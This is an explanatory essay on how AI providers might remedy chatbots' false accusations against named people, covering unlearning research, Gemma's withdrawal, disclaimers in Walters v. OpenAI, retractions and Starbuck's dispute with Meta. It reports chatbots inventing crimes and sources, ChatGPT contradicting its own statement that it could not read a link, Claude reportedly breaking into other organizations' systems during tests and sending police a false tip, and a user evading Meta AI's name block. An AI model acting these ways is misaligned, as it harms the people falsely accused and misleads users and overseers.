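TOFU has long been the standard test, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still called it the field's de facto testbed in December 2025. But researchers now score the results more strictly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) judges forgetting on RWKU by the model's worst answer rather than its average. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) likewise passes a method only if no paraphrase of a question recovers the forgotten content. Suppose a chatbot gives harmless answers to 19 of 20 versions of a question and calls a woman a fraudster in the other. An average would show a 5% failure rate, but the method fails under the stricter rule, which is closer to how she would see it.

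Researchers also test whether forgotten content returns after further training. *RepSelect* (2026) made a model forget ten of RWKU's famous people, using 801 passages about them. A simulated attacker then retrained the model on half of the passages, and the researchers used 164 fill-in sentences to check how much the model could recall.

With most established unlearning methods, a model quickly relearns the forgotten content when it is trained on that content again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found this for gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training after retraining models on the forgotten TOFU authors. The paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning better but did not match a model trained from the start without those authors. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes current techniques as fragile.

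*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports the strongest recent figures. Its method, PARS, resisted further training, adversarial prompts and repeated sampling better than all the others tested. After further training on part of the forgotten news text, word-for-word recall was 61% lower with PARS than with SAM, another method designed to resist relearning, but recall of the underlying knowledge was only 19% lower. The 19% matters more to an accused person, because an accusation does harm however it is worded.

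These tests all concern content that the model had actually learned. Further training could bring back an invented accusation only if the new text contained it or made the same guess more likely. That can happen without an attacker, for example if the new text includes newspaper reports about the false claims against Hood and Turley.

### Why removal and suppression differ

The best-known critique of unlearning is *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers from universities, companies and civil society. The paper separates two aims that people often confuse. Removal means taking data out of training so that it cannot have influenced the weights, while suppression means making certain output less likely. Succeeding at one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, an image model trained without any unlicensed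 pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw the character recognizably if it had learned from personal photographs that included him.

Removal does little to correct a fabricated allegation, because the training data contain no accusation to remove. It could even make things worse. If OpenAI retrained a model without the articles about Hood, the model would lose the information that he reported the bribery, but it might still produce a guess that he committed it when a question linked him to the scandal. Bogen and colleagues note that false output can harm people just as true output can, so suppression is the more suitable aim.

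They doubt that suppression will ever be perfect. A user or a search engine can put the removed information back into the prompt, and the model can then use it as if it had never been removed. In a product that searches the web, an article about the old accusation could undo the unlearning. They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, rather than expect a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing.

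Two papers from 2026 develop the argument further, and neither presents unlearning as a complete solution. One, led by Triantafillou, who also worked on the earlier paper, distinguishes "untraining", which reverses the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes the whole pattern they represent. A provider that trains a model against 50 false answers about a woman needs unlearning, because it wants the model to stop making every accusation of that kind, including those it has not yet produced. The paper lists as an open question how many examples this requires.

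*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) argues that developers should guarantee a limit on unwanted output instead of trying to imitate a retrained model. Similar weights do not ensure similar behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. If a is 10,000 and x is 1, changing b by 0.001 changes the output by 10. The paper adds that a company can forge a convincing record of having unlearned something, so a complainant has good reason to care more about test results than about an account of the training.

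Someone a chatbot has falsely accused would find it much more useful to be told that at most one answer in 10,000 will falsely accuse her than that the model has "forgotten" her. But the guarantees Alkhatib and colleagues build on assume that future questions resemble the ones used in the test, and they hold only on average. If false accusations are limited to 0.1% of answers about 1,000 people who are asked about equally often, the chatbot could accuse one of them in every answer about her and never accuse the other 999. An accused person therefore needs a limit for questions about herself.

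### No confirmed repair for a named person

In the public statements reported from these disputes, no provider confirms using fine-tuning, editing or unlearning to correct a model for a named complainant. Hood's case comes closest, because a newer version of ChatGPT described his role correctly, but OpenAI did not explain the change. The newer model may have had more information about the scandal, and OpenAI also blocked his name.

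Providers have practical reasons to avoid such repairs. They replace their models often, and they would have to repeat the work and the tests for each new model. General training against guessing also improves the product for everyone, so a company can justify its cost more easily than the cost of a repair for one person.

### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

A provider can also withdraw the model. In autumn 2025 Google did this in one place after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, she questioned a Google vice-president about claims Google's open Gemma models had made about Starbuck. He replied that hallucinations were a known problem and that Google was working hard to reduce them.

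The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about an accusation against herself. Gemma had been asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", a leading but ordinary yes-or-no question to which the answer was no. It produced a story about a 1987 campaign for the state senate, claiming that a state trooper had accused her of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs and of a relationship that involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote that there was no such trooper or accusation, and that her campaign took place in 1998. The links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated articles.

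She asked Google to explain the error by 6 November, remove the defamatory material from Gemma and prevent similar output. She published the letter on Friday 31 October, hours before Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*).

Google announced the decision in a post on X that did not mention the details of her letter. The post, as quoted by VentureBeat, said Google had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model," Google wrote, adding that it was ending access there to prevent confusion. The timing strongly suggests that the letter prompted the decision, though Google's explanation is plausible, since AI Studio required users to confirm that they were developers.

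Google kept Gemma available through its API, according to *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office that reprints a news report. In a second letter on 19 November, Blackburn wrote that Google had acknowledged that developers still had full access, and that they had already used the same weights in hundreds of applications. Removing Gemma from AI Studio therefore protected her only from answers people would have received there.

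She also reported that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that the harm was avoidable. One harmless answer is weak evidence of that, especially since Gemini can search the web. Still, the comparison supports the narrower claim that Google offered the public a model with fewer safeguards than it knew how to build. Her charge that Google's models are biased against conservatives has weaker support, because the letters include no comparison with false claims about other politicians.

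The Gemma family's absence from AI Studio was also temporary. Google released a new generation, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*), and its announcement, *Gemma 4*, invited people to try the two larger versions in AI Studio. The family was therefore absent from the site for about five months at most. The announcement describes improvements in reasoning, coding and other skills, but doesn't mention false accusations or Blackburn.

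### Why Google cannot recall the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model receives its weights as a file, which they can run without contacting Google. A copy on a laptop with no internet connection will produce the same output next year as it does today. Google can delete the file from its own pages and ask other websites to do the same, but it cannot change or delete the copies already on people's computers.

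By April 2026, according to Google, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and created over 100,000 variants. These figures cover every generation of Gemma, and one developer may download a model many times. If Google published a new version to correct a fabricated accusation and 99% of the variants switched to it, about 1,000 would still run on the old weights. Further training for other purposes might have stopped some of those from making the accusation, but nobody could know which without testing each one.

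Google has some legal power over Gemma models released before Gemma 4. The *Gemma Terms of Use* for those models allow it to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that it reasonably believes break the agreement. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy. But a developer who runs Gemma lawfully has not broken the terms just because the model generates a false accusation of a crime. Google would also have to find the users who had broken the terms and rely on them to delete the file. Gemma 4 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants permanent permission to use and copy the model, so Google has even less power to demand its return.

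Google also cannot add a filter to copies that other people run. Bogen and colleagues point out that open weights come without such safeguards, so each developer has to build them into the product. Even if Google had made the model unlearn the accusation before release, anyone with the weights could train it further, which is how researchers recover unlearned content.

Withdrawing a model is far more effective when it runs only on the provider's servers, because the company can switch off the old version for every user at once. Something like this seems to have happened later with Gemma 3. In an undated thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemma 3 API not working*, users report that requests to the model had begun to fail while Gemma 4 still worked. The thread does not connect this with any accusation. Users who relied on Google's servers for Gemma 3 lost access, but those who had downloaded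 the weights could keep using it, and their copies might still produce false claims about Blackburn.

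## Warnings that the answer may be wrong

Providers can warn readers that any answer may be wrong, even though they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and OpenAI argues that it cannot feasibly check every answer from the models it runs itself. A warning does not change the model or the answer, so readers still see a false accusation alongside the model's correct statements and have to tell them apart.

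### Where readers see a warning

A provider can put a warning in the terms people accept when they open an account, in a notice at login, under the text box, in the answer itself, or in a label on an AI Overview. These warnings don't all reach the same people. Someone who reads an AI Overview may never have accepted any terms, and someone who receives a screenshot of a chat sees a warning only if the screenshot includes it.

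OpenAI has warned users that ChatGPT's answers may be wrong since it released the product. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a brief from Mark Walters's lawsuit against the company, quotes the first announcement, which stated that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". In May 2023 the line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use at that time advised users to check the accuracy of output "as appropriate for your use case".

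By mid-2025, OpenAI's terms required users to check its output, where earlier terms had only advised it. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the terms as stating that "you must evaluate Output for accuracy" and should not rely on it as "a sole source of truth or factual information". This change puts more of the responsibility for an error on the user.

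All of this wording is general. The same line appears under a recipe and under an accusation of murder.

### A lawsuit that ChatGPT could not read

The leading case on such warnings concerns Mark Walters, who hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a news site on the same subject, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group. On 3 May 2023 the SAF sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release that linked to the complaint, which he asked ChatGPT to summarize.

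Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a new chat and entered only the web address. According to OpenAI, the reply came one second later and stated that ChatGPT had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the address again, the reply included an apology and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer and chief financial officer. He entered the address a third time and asked, "can you read this". The reply was yes, and it named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

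Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. The model also produced the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. In the invented complaint, the SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of spending the group's money on himself and manipulating bank statements, according to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025).

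The model summarized the complaint correctly in the chat where the prompt included the text. In the other chat, it had little more than a web address containing "saf.org" and "Complaint", and a request to list the accusations against the defendant. It probably wrote the kind of accusation that complaints against an organization's officers tend to contain, then added the name of someone associated with the SAF.

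Riehl looked online for news of the alleged embezzlement and found nothing. The case number in the invented complaint belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked ChatGPT for news reports, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. His business partner suggested asking Gottlieb, who confirmed that the story was false, calling it "completely made up, crazy, never happened". This took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the claim.

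The next day Riehl and Walters each re-entered the original questions word for word, and neither got the accusation. OpenAI called the error a "momentary misstep". If each man tried once, two attempts without the accusation are compatible with an error rate as high as 78%.

### Why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. In January 2024, the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case and gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. She found that the answer had no defamatory meaning, that Walters had not proved fault, and that he could not recover any damages, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

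Under Georgia law, the test for a statement's meaning is whether a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had used ChatGPT for months and knew from experience that it could give "flat-out fictional responses". He had seen the warnings, and ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her conclusion that such a reader would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". She also found that Riehl himself had not believed it.

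Walters could not show fault because he had no evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Cason again relied on the warnings. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes her finding that "robust and recurrent warnings to users about the possibility of hallucinations" were part of OpenAI's reasonable care. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things about people. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. She added that Walters was a limited public figure and had not shown actual malice.

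Walters admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him. He argued that the law presumes harm from a false accusation of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. OpenAI had also obtained text messages in which he told friends about the "massive publicity" the case had brought him.

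After the ruling, Walters' lawyer, John Monroe, told Law.com that he and his client were "considering our options", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. A year later, a review of the case on the media law blog Inforrm mentioned no appeal.

### What Riehl believed

The finding that Riehl did not believe the accusation is the most doubtful part of the ruling. OpenAI relied on his testimony that he "knew something was off" and could not trust ChatGPT. But Walters quotes other parts of the same deposition, where Riehl called the answer "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". By that account, he did not know the claim was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. A court considering summary judgment must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing it,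 so Walters had a good argument that a jury should decide what Riehl believed.

The parties also disagreed about how much weight to give ChatGPT's more specific messages. Riehl testified that he disbelieved the message that ChatGPT had no internet access, because it later produced convincing statements that it did. This seems a natural reaction when a program's output first states that it can't read a document and then describes the contents. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Walters replied that by then the chat concerned *Gottlieb v. Walters*, an invented case, so the date of the real one did not matter.

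In a footnote to its brief, OpenAI acknowledges that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit in files that were not publicly accessible. OpenAI argues that no reasonable user could have read the output that way.

Riehl had known Walters for more than ten years. He had the real complaint, sat on the board of the organization that had supposedly lost the money, and could telephone the man who had supposedly sued. He still suspected his friend for part of an afternoon, and a stranger without these advantages might well have gone on suspecting him. Riehl's case shows that someone can read a warning, know from experience that it is true, and still give the accusation some credence, though one unusually well-informed reader is not enough to show how warnings affect readers in general.

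Riehl's search also shows why it is hard to follow the instruction to check. A reader can look up a person's correct birthday, but hardly any document states that a particular man did not embezzle money. Riehl found no news coverage, which could equally mean that the accusation was invented or that no newspaper had covered the lawsuit. The unrelated case number was better evidence, but many readers wouldn't know to look for it.

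### Does a warned reader read a claim of fact?

OpenAI argues that its warnings change what ChatGPT's words mean, because a reader who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes about people does not take a sentence about embezzlement as a report that someone embezzled. Johnson (2025), in *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court*, quotes the company's description of its warnings as "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific". The warnings specified that errors could involve people but did not mention Walters.

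OpenAI cited several cases in which cautious language protected a statement. In one, a defendant had stated that an adverse audit "should prove" fraud at a company, and in another, a consumer organization had advised caution in dealing with a charity. Walters answered that the doubt or opinion in those cases was in the statement itself, whereas ChatGPT presented the embezzlement as fact and OpenAI added a generic disclaimer elsewhere. The distinction is fair, because readers can see from "should prove" how sure the writer is about that fraud, but they can't use a disclaimer that appears under every answer to work out which answers to doubt.

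Walters also cited a Georgia decision holding that labelling a story "fiction" or "novel" does not protect it if readers could reasonably understand it as describing real events. He considered this defence even weaker for ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered to the public as a research tool. According to an earlier AEI article, OpenAI's defence implies that users should treat the chatbot's output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law.

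Eugene Volokh writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that a label that actually describes a text as fiction may well be effective, but that chatbot companies don't use one because it would be a poor business model. Instead, they "tout their general reliability" and merely acknowledge a risk of error. He compares them to an imaginary newspaper, the Daily Tattler, that labels its stories "rumor" and blames stupid readers for trusting them. He argues that the newspaper would lose under established libel law, but leaves open whether public policy might justify treating an AI company more leniently.

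The reason AEI offers is that if warnings and serious efforts to reduce errors protect a company, it has an incentive to provide both, and that journalists have an incentive to check what a chatbot produces because a newspaper that prints an invented crime can still be sued. These incentives work reasonably well when the reader is a publisher, but they do little about customers who quietly cancel a contract, as Wolf River Electric says its customers did after reading Google's summary.

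Riehl accepted OpenAI's terms twice, once for the free version of ChatGPT and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the chat. A person whom a chatbot accuses may never have seen the terms. This is a strong objection to warnings as a remedy, because the user accepts some errors in exchange for a useful tool, but the accused person bears the harm without any benefit. The objection doesn't defeat OpenAI's legal argument, which depends on what the reader understood.

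Later courts have not simply adopted Cason's reasoning. Adams let Robby Starbuck's case against Google proceed without proof that any recipient believed the statements. In James Keene's case, Mealey's reports that Google argued ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because of its disclaimers. Durkin has yet to decide whether users saw a disclaimer at all. The Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google despite its warnings.

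Google's argument is harder to accept than OpenAI's. Riehl was pressing a chatbot to read a document it had just told him it couldn't open. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants a fact, and Google puts its summary, with links to sources, above the other results.

The argument may also weaken as the products improve. Inforrm expects people to treat AI output as authoritative more often as they come to trust it, regardless of disclaimers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* quotes a similar observation, that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. A reader who has found 200 answers in a row to be correct has good reason to believe the next one, and a warning that also appeared under the other 200 gives no reason to treat it differently. Cason relied heavily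 on Riehl's experience of fictional answers, which fewer users of the 2026 models may share.

### Believing readers, notified providers and provable losses

Eric Goldman's blog says the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance, but points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. It also notes that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard that a court then uses to judge whether the company took enough care. Haynes Boone stresses that the ruling comes from one trial court and rests on facts unlikely to recur. Several of the other disputes differ from this case on the points that decided it.

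| | Walters | What another case might involve |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | A warned board member who found the truth within 90 minutes | A reader who believes the claim, as the Sipekne'katik First Nation apparently did when it cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert |
| The provider's knowledge | None until he sued | A complaint before the claim came back, as Keene and Starbuck allege |
| The loss | None, by his own admission | Cancelled contracts, as Wolf River alleges |

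If a reader believes the accusation, OpenAI loses only part of its defence. Cason mainly asked what a reasonable reader in the same position would have understood, so a provider could still argue that the reader was careless to ignore the warning. The strength of that argument would depend on what the reader knew. Riehl had seen the chatbot make mistakes before and had the real document in front of him, whereas someone searching for a fiddler's name might know nothing about him and have no reason to expect an error.

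Notice of a false accusation undermines the defence more seriously, because the provider then knows about that particular accusation and not just about errors in general. Walters also tried this argument. He objected in his brief that even after OpenAI learned of the false claims about him, its witness would not say whether the company had done anything to prevent them from recurring. This did not help him, because he was suing over an answer that came before his complaint.

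A victim who can prove a loss would overcome the third ground but would still need to win on the other two. Wolf River would still lose, despite its lost contracts, if a Minnesota court decided that no reasonable customer takes an AI Overview as fact. That ruling would be much harder to justify than the one against Walters, because Wolf River's customers apparently believed the overview and acted on it.

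### Warnings about a single accusation

A warning would be more useful if it addressed the specific accusation. A program that checks citations, like those used to repair search-based products, could add a line such as "We found no source for this claim about a criminal conviction" beside the sentence.

In the earlier example of 1,000 accusations, 50 are false, and the checker catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. A general warning appears on all 1,000, so only one in 20 of the accusations marked is false. A specific warning, shown only on flagged accusations, would appear on 45 false ones and about 48 accurate ones, so almost half of those marked would be false. Readers would know where to be suspicious and could still see the 48 accurate accusations, which would be lost from the public record if everything flagged were deleted. The checker would miss five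 false accusations, and some readers might trust those more because they carry no warning.

The provider should generate such a warning with a separate program, because a model's own caveats are predicted text like the rest of its answer. ChatGPT correctly stated that it could not read the SAF's complaint, but contradicted itself two messages later, and Riehl believed the wrong statement. A separate program could have displayed a notice throughout the chat that ChatGPT had not opened the document.

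If the checker finds no source for a crime, though, there seems to be little reason to display the accusation. The 45 people falsely accused would prefer deletion to a warning, and readers would lose little. A specific warning makes more sense when sources exist but support a weaker claim. In Sergii Grybniak's case, the product could have corrected the error and kept the accurate part of the story by noting that a regulator had alleged the fraud but no court had found it proven.

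Providers also have a legal reason to prefer a general warning to one attached to a specific accusation. Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods, and compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not". Cason rejected the argument, but it would be stronger against a provider that attached a warning to one accusation, because the provider's own software would have flagged the claim and displayed it anyway. The warning also wouldn't necessarily protect the statement legally. Volokh distinguishes fiction, which is protected, from a factual assertion about which the speaker "expresses uncertainty, or even disbelief", which is not.

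A company that follows these incentives will keep one vague warning under every answer. The warning costs the company almost nothing, hides no accurate information, and in a case like Walters' may spare it from paying damages. But the next person who asks about the accused can still read, falsely, that he embezzled money.

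## Retractions, apologies and settlements

Blocking a name, correcting a model and adding a warning affect only future answers. If an employer turned down a job applicant last month after reading a chatbot's false claim that she had been convicted of fraud, the employer may go on believing it for years.

A newspaper that publishes a false accusation can print a correction, which many of the article's readers will see, and attach it to the online version for everyone else. A chatbot gives each answer to one user in a private chat, and the next user may get a different accusation or none. If OpenAI posted a correction on its website, hardly anyone who had read the false claim would see it, and most people who saw the correction would be hearing about the accusation for the first time.

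### What a retraction would involve

A provider could send the correction only to people who had received the accusation. It would first search its stored conversations for the accused person's name. Many results would concern namesakes or harmless questions, so a program would have to pick out the answers that made the accusation, however it was worded. A language model can recognize the same claim in different wordings reasonably well.

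Somebody would then have to decide which statements were false. This is easiest when the crime is wholly invented, because the company can write that its product had no source for the claim without investigating the person's life. If real documents exist, as in Sergii Grybniak's dispute with the SEC, staff would have to compare each answer with what the court decided. Finally, the company would notify the users by email or with a note in the old chat.

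Suppose 10,000 stored conversations mention a man, and 500 of them contain a false claim that he committed fraud. A program that catches 95% of the accusations and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations would find 475 of the 500, but it would also flag 190 conversations without the claim. If the company emailed every user whose chat was flagged, 190 people would learn of the accusation from the message retracting it. A note beside the false sentence in the old chat would be safer, though a user who never reopens the chat would miss it. Employees could check the 665 flagged conversations first, but that would mean reading private chats.

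Even a fully automatic search poses a privacy risk. People ask chatbots about others for reasons they may want to keep secret. A woman might ask about a former partner because she is afraid of him, and an emailed correction naming him could endanger her if he can see her inbox. The provider can limit the harm by never telling the accused person who asked and by showing the correction only inside the user's account.

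The provider would still be unable to contact many readers. Some will have deleted the conversation, and others will have seen an AI Overview without signing in. If another company's chatbot ran on the provider's model, that company may hold the only record. The provider also cannot use its logs to find people who saw a screenshot or heard the claim from a friend.

Providers also have a legal reason not to search their logs for who received a fabricated accusation. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that anyone else read the accusation, and a search would produce that evidence. Robby Starbuck, for example, could use a real count of recipients in his case against Google to replace the figure of 2.8 million that Gemini generated, but Google has little reason to produce one voluntarily.

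No provider is known to have sent such corrections for a person its product falsely accused. OpenAI's removal policy covers ChatGPT's future output, and the apologies James Keene says he received from Google went only to him. Companies have searched their own records for other purposes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a staff review of transcripts from the company's security tests, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. Reviewing test records did not raise the same privacy problem as reading customers' chats. Anthropic has also told a recipient about a false statement, although that statement accused nobody identifiable. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude sent Philadelphia police an invented murder tip in July,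 and that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and informed the police on 7 October. It also reports that the police system had flagged the tip as spam and investigators never received it.

### Starbuck's dispute with Meta

Starbuck's earlier dispute, with Meta, led to an unusually public apology. In August 2024 he was campaigning against diversity policies at the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) quotes a post in which Starbuck says a dealership that was unhappy with him posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The screenshot contained the false claim that he had been at the Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been arrested.

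According to his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), Starbuck then asked Meta AI what a company should do when its AI spreads false and harmful information about someone. It recommended an apology, a retraction, an investigation, better safeguards and compensation. The same day, his lawyer sent Meta a letter quoting these recommendations and asking the company to follow them.

Four days later, an email from a Facebook support address suggested that the lawyer contact "the party responsible for posting the content", although Meta's own chatbot had generated it. On 23 August, Meta's outside lawyer said in a phone call that the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about Starbuck. She also pointed to Meta AI's disclaimer and said that Meta considered the matter closed. According to Starbuck, she offered no apology or compensation, and no explanation to Meta AI's users.

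The claim allegedly reappeared in December, in answers to a relative and a colleague. By April 2025, Meta AI would not give written answers to questions that named Starbuck, but he easily got around this by asking who was credited with changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and its next answer linked him to the riot again.

Starbuck sued Meta for more than $5 million on 29 April 2025 and posted a video about the case. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, replied on X that the situation was "unacceptable". Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck says it's too late for Meta to apologize* quotes Kaplan's apology "for the results it shared about you" and his admission that Meta's fix had not addressed the underlying problem. Starbuck answered that nearly a year had passed and that people had published private information about his children. He wanted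 long-term changes, payment and a formal public apology.

Robby Starbuck and Meta settled his defamation lawsuit over its AI chatbot in August. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team, helping it reduce political bias and hallucinations. Meta would not comment on any financial terms or on whether it was paying him for this work, Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*.

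The settlement did little to correct the public record. Kaplan admits in his post that Meta AI gave bad results about Starbuck but does not specify them, so a reader would not learn that Starbuck was in Tennessee during the riot. His joint statement with Starbuck credits Meta with "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias and doesn't mention the riot. Neither text reached the users who had received the accusation through Meta AI, unless they followed the news. People had viewed the screenshots on X more than 2,320 times by the time Starbuck sued.

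Starbuck's public denials probably did more good. His complaint includes an answer from ChatGPT stating that no credible evidence placed him at the Capitol and that the claim came from a hallucination by Meta's chatbot. But Google's products allegedly linked him to the riot even after the settlement, which did not bind Google.

A person without a following could hardly have obtained the same result, and would probably have received something closer to the email from Facebook support. Starbuck had a lawyer on the first day and an audience that Meta cared about. He says that in April 2025, weeks before he sued, Meta's head of public policy asked him to help publicize its policy changes. The settlement also came shortly after President Trump ordered the federal government not to buy politically biased AI models, and Duffy describes a broader shift to the right at Meta that year. Even Starbuck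 waited almost nine months for an apology, and got it only after he sued and posted the video.

A private person who can prove a loss might still get money, which could help with lost wages or legal bills, but a confidential payment leaves neighbours and employers believing the accusation. An accused person who cares about reputation should therefore ask for a statement he can publish that identifies the false claim and admits the product had no basis for it. Such a statement would have cost Meta far less than giving Starbuck a consultancy, and he could have shown it to anyone who asked about the riot.

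### How well corrections work

Readers who see a correction may still be influenced by what they read first. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a warehouse fire spread because of carelessly stored flammable materials, and later learn that this was untrue. When researchers ask why the fire spread so quickly, many participants still mention the materials.

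The effect seems less consistent for accusations against a person. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments on how people judge a fictitious man called John. In the first, 301 American participants, in three groups of about 100, read 27 short statements about John, most of them neutral. For two groups, the thirteenth statement was that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Only one of those groups read a retraction, as the nineteenth statement. The third group read a neutral statement in place of the affair. Participants then rated John's likability on 11 items and answered questions about his character.

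The other two experiments used different accusations. The retracted accusation still harmed people's impression of John in one of the three experiments, but participants discounted it fully in two.

These results are encouraging for people who can get a correction to the right readers. But the experiments made correction easy, since the retraction came only six statements after the accusation and participants had no earlier opinion of John. An employer might receive a correction months after rejecting an applicant, and would then have to admit that it had made a bad decision.

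Retractions seem to work less well when the accusation fits what readers already believe. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read that a fictional politician had accepted donations from a convicted felon. A correction did not fully restore their opinion of him if he belonged to the party they opposed. Starbuck's critics might also keep associating him with the Capitol riot because the claim fits their view of his politics.

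A correction works better when it offers another explanation. In the warehouse experiments, telling people that arson caused the fire can stop them from blaming the flammable materials, because they no longer need the materials to explain the fire. For Keene, a good correction would state that Google's summary attributed to him the history of Larry Hall, the prisoner he had informed on. For Brian Hood, it would state that he reported the bribery. If the crime was invented, there is no true version to offer, but the correction can still explain that the chatbot generated the claim without a source.

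In its review of earlier research, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) adds that timing, repetition and the credibility of the source also affect how well corrections work. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* explains that familiar claims are easier to believe once people forget where they heard them, so repeating the accusation is risky. A provider should therefore mention the false claim once, briefly, and spend the rest of the message on what is true.

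Companies might keep more of their users' trust if a chatbot corrects its own errors than if the correction comes from another source. In an experiment with 120 people, reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), a friendly chatbot made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The same chatbot, a different "expert" chatbot or a web page then corrected the error. All three reduced belief in the claim equally well. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the original chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 if it had corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

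The chatbot made a mistake in every group, so the experiment can't show how much the error itself reduced trust. A false claim about spinach is also much less serious than one about a neighbour's criminal record. Still, the result gives some support for putting a correction in the original chat, where a user is also more likely to see it than on a separate web page.

### Volokh's duty to block after notice

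Eugene Volokh's 2023 article "Large Libel Models?" proposes what a provider should have to do once it knows about a false accusation. His main example is a man he calls R.R. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT claimed that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and supported this with an invented Reuters quote.

If R.R. tells OpenAI that the quote does not exist and that no federal prosecution took place, staff can check both points with a few searches. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that the company should then add the accusation to a list of assertions its product must not output, and have a program check each answer against the list before the user sees it. If the company does nothing and the accusation reappears, Volokh would count that as actual malice.

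Unlike OpenAI's name block, the table lists claims instead of names, so ChatGPT could still describe R.R.'s career and would omit only the sentence about the guilty plea. Volokh accepts that such a filter would sometimes miss a reworded accusation and sometimes block a harmless sentence. For example, it might block the statement that a chatbot had falsely accused R.R. of wire fraud, which someone who had read the accusation needs to know.

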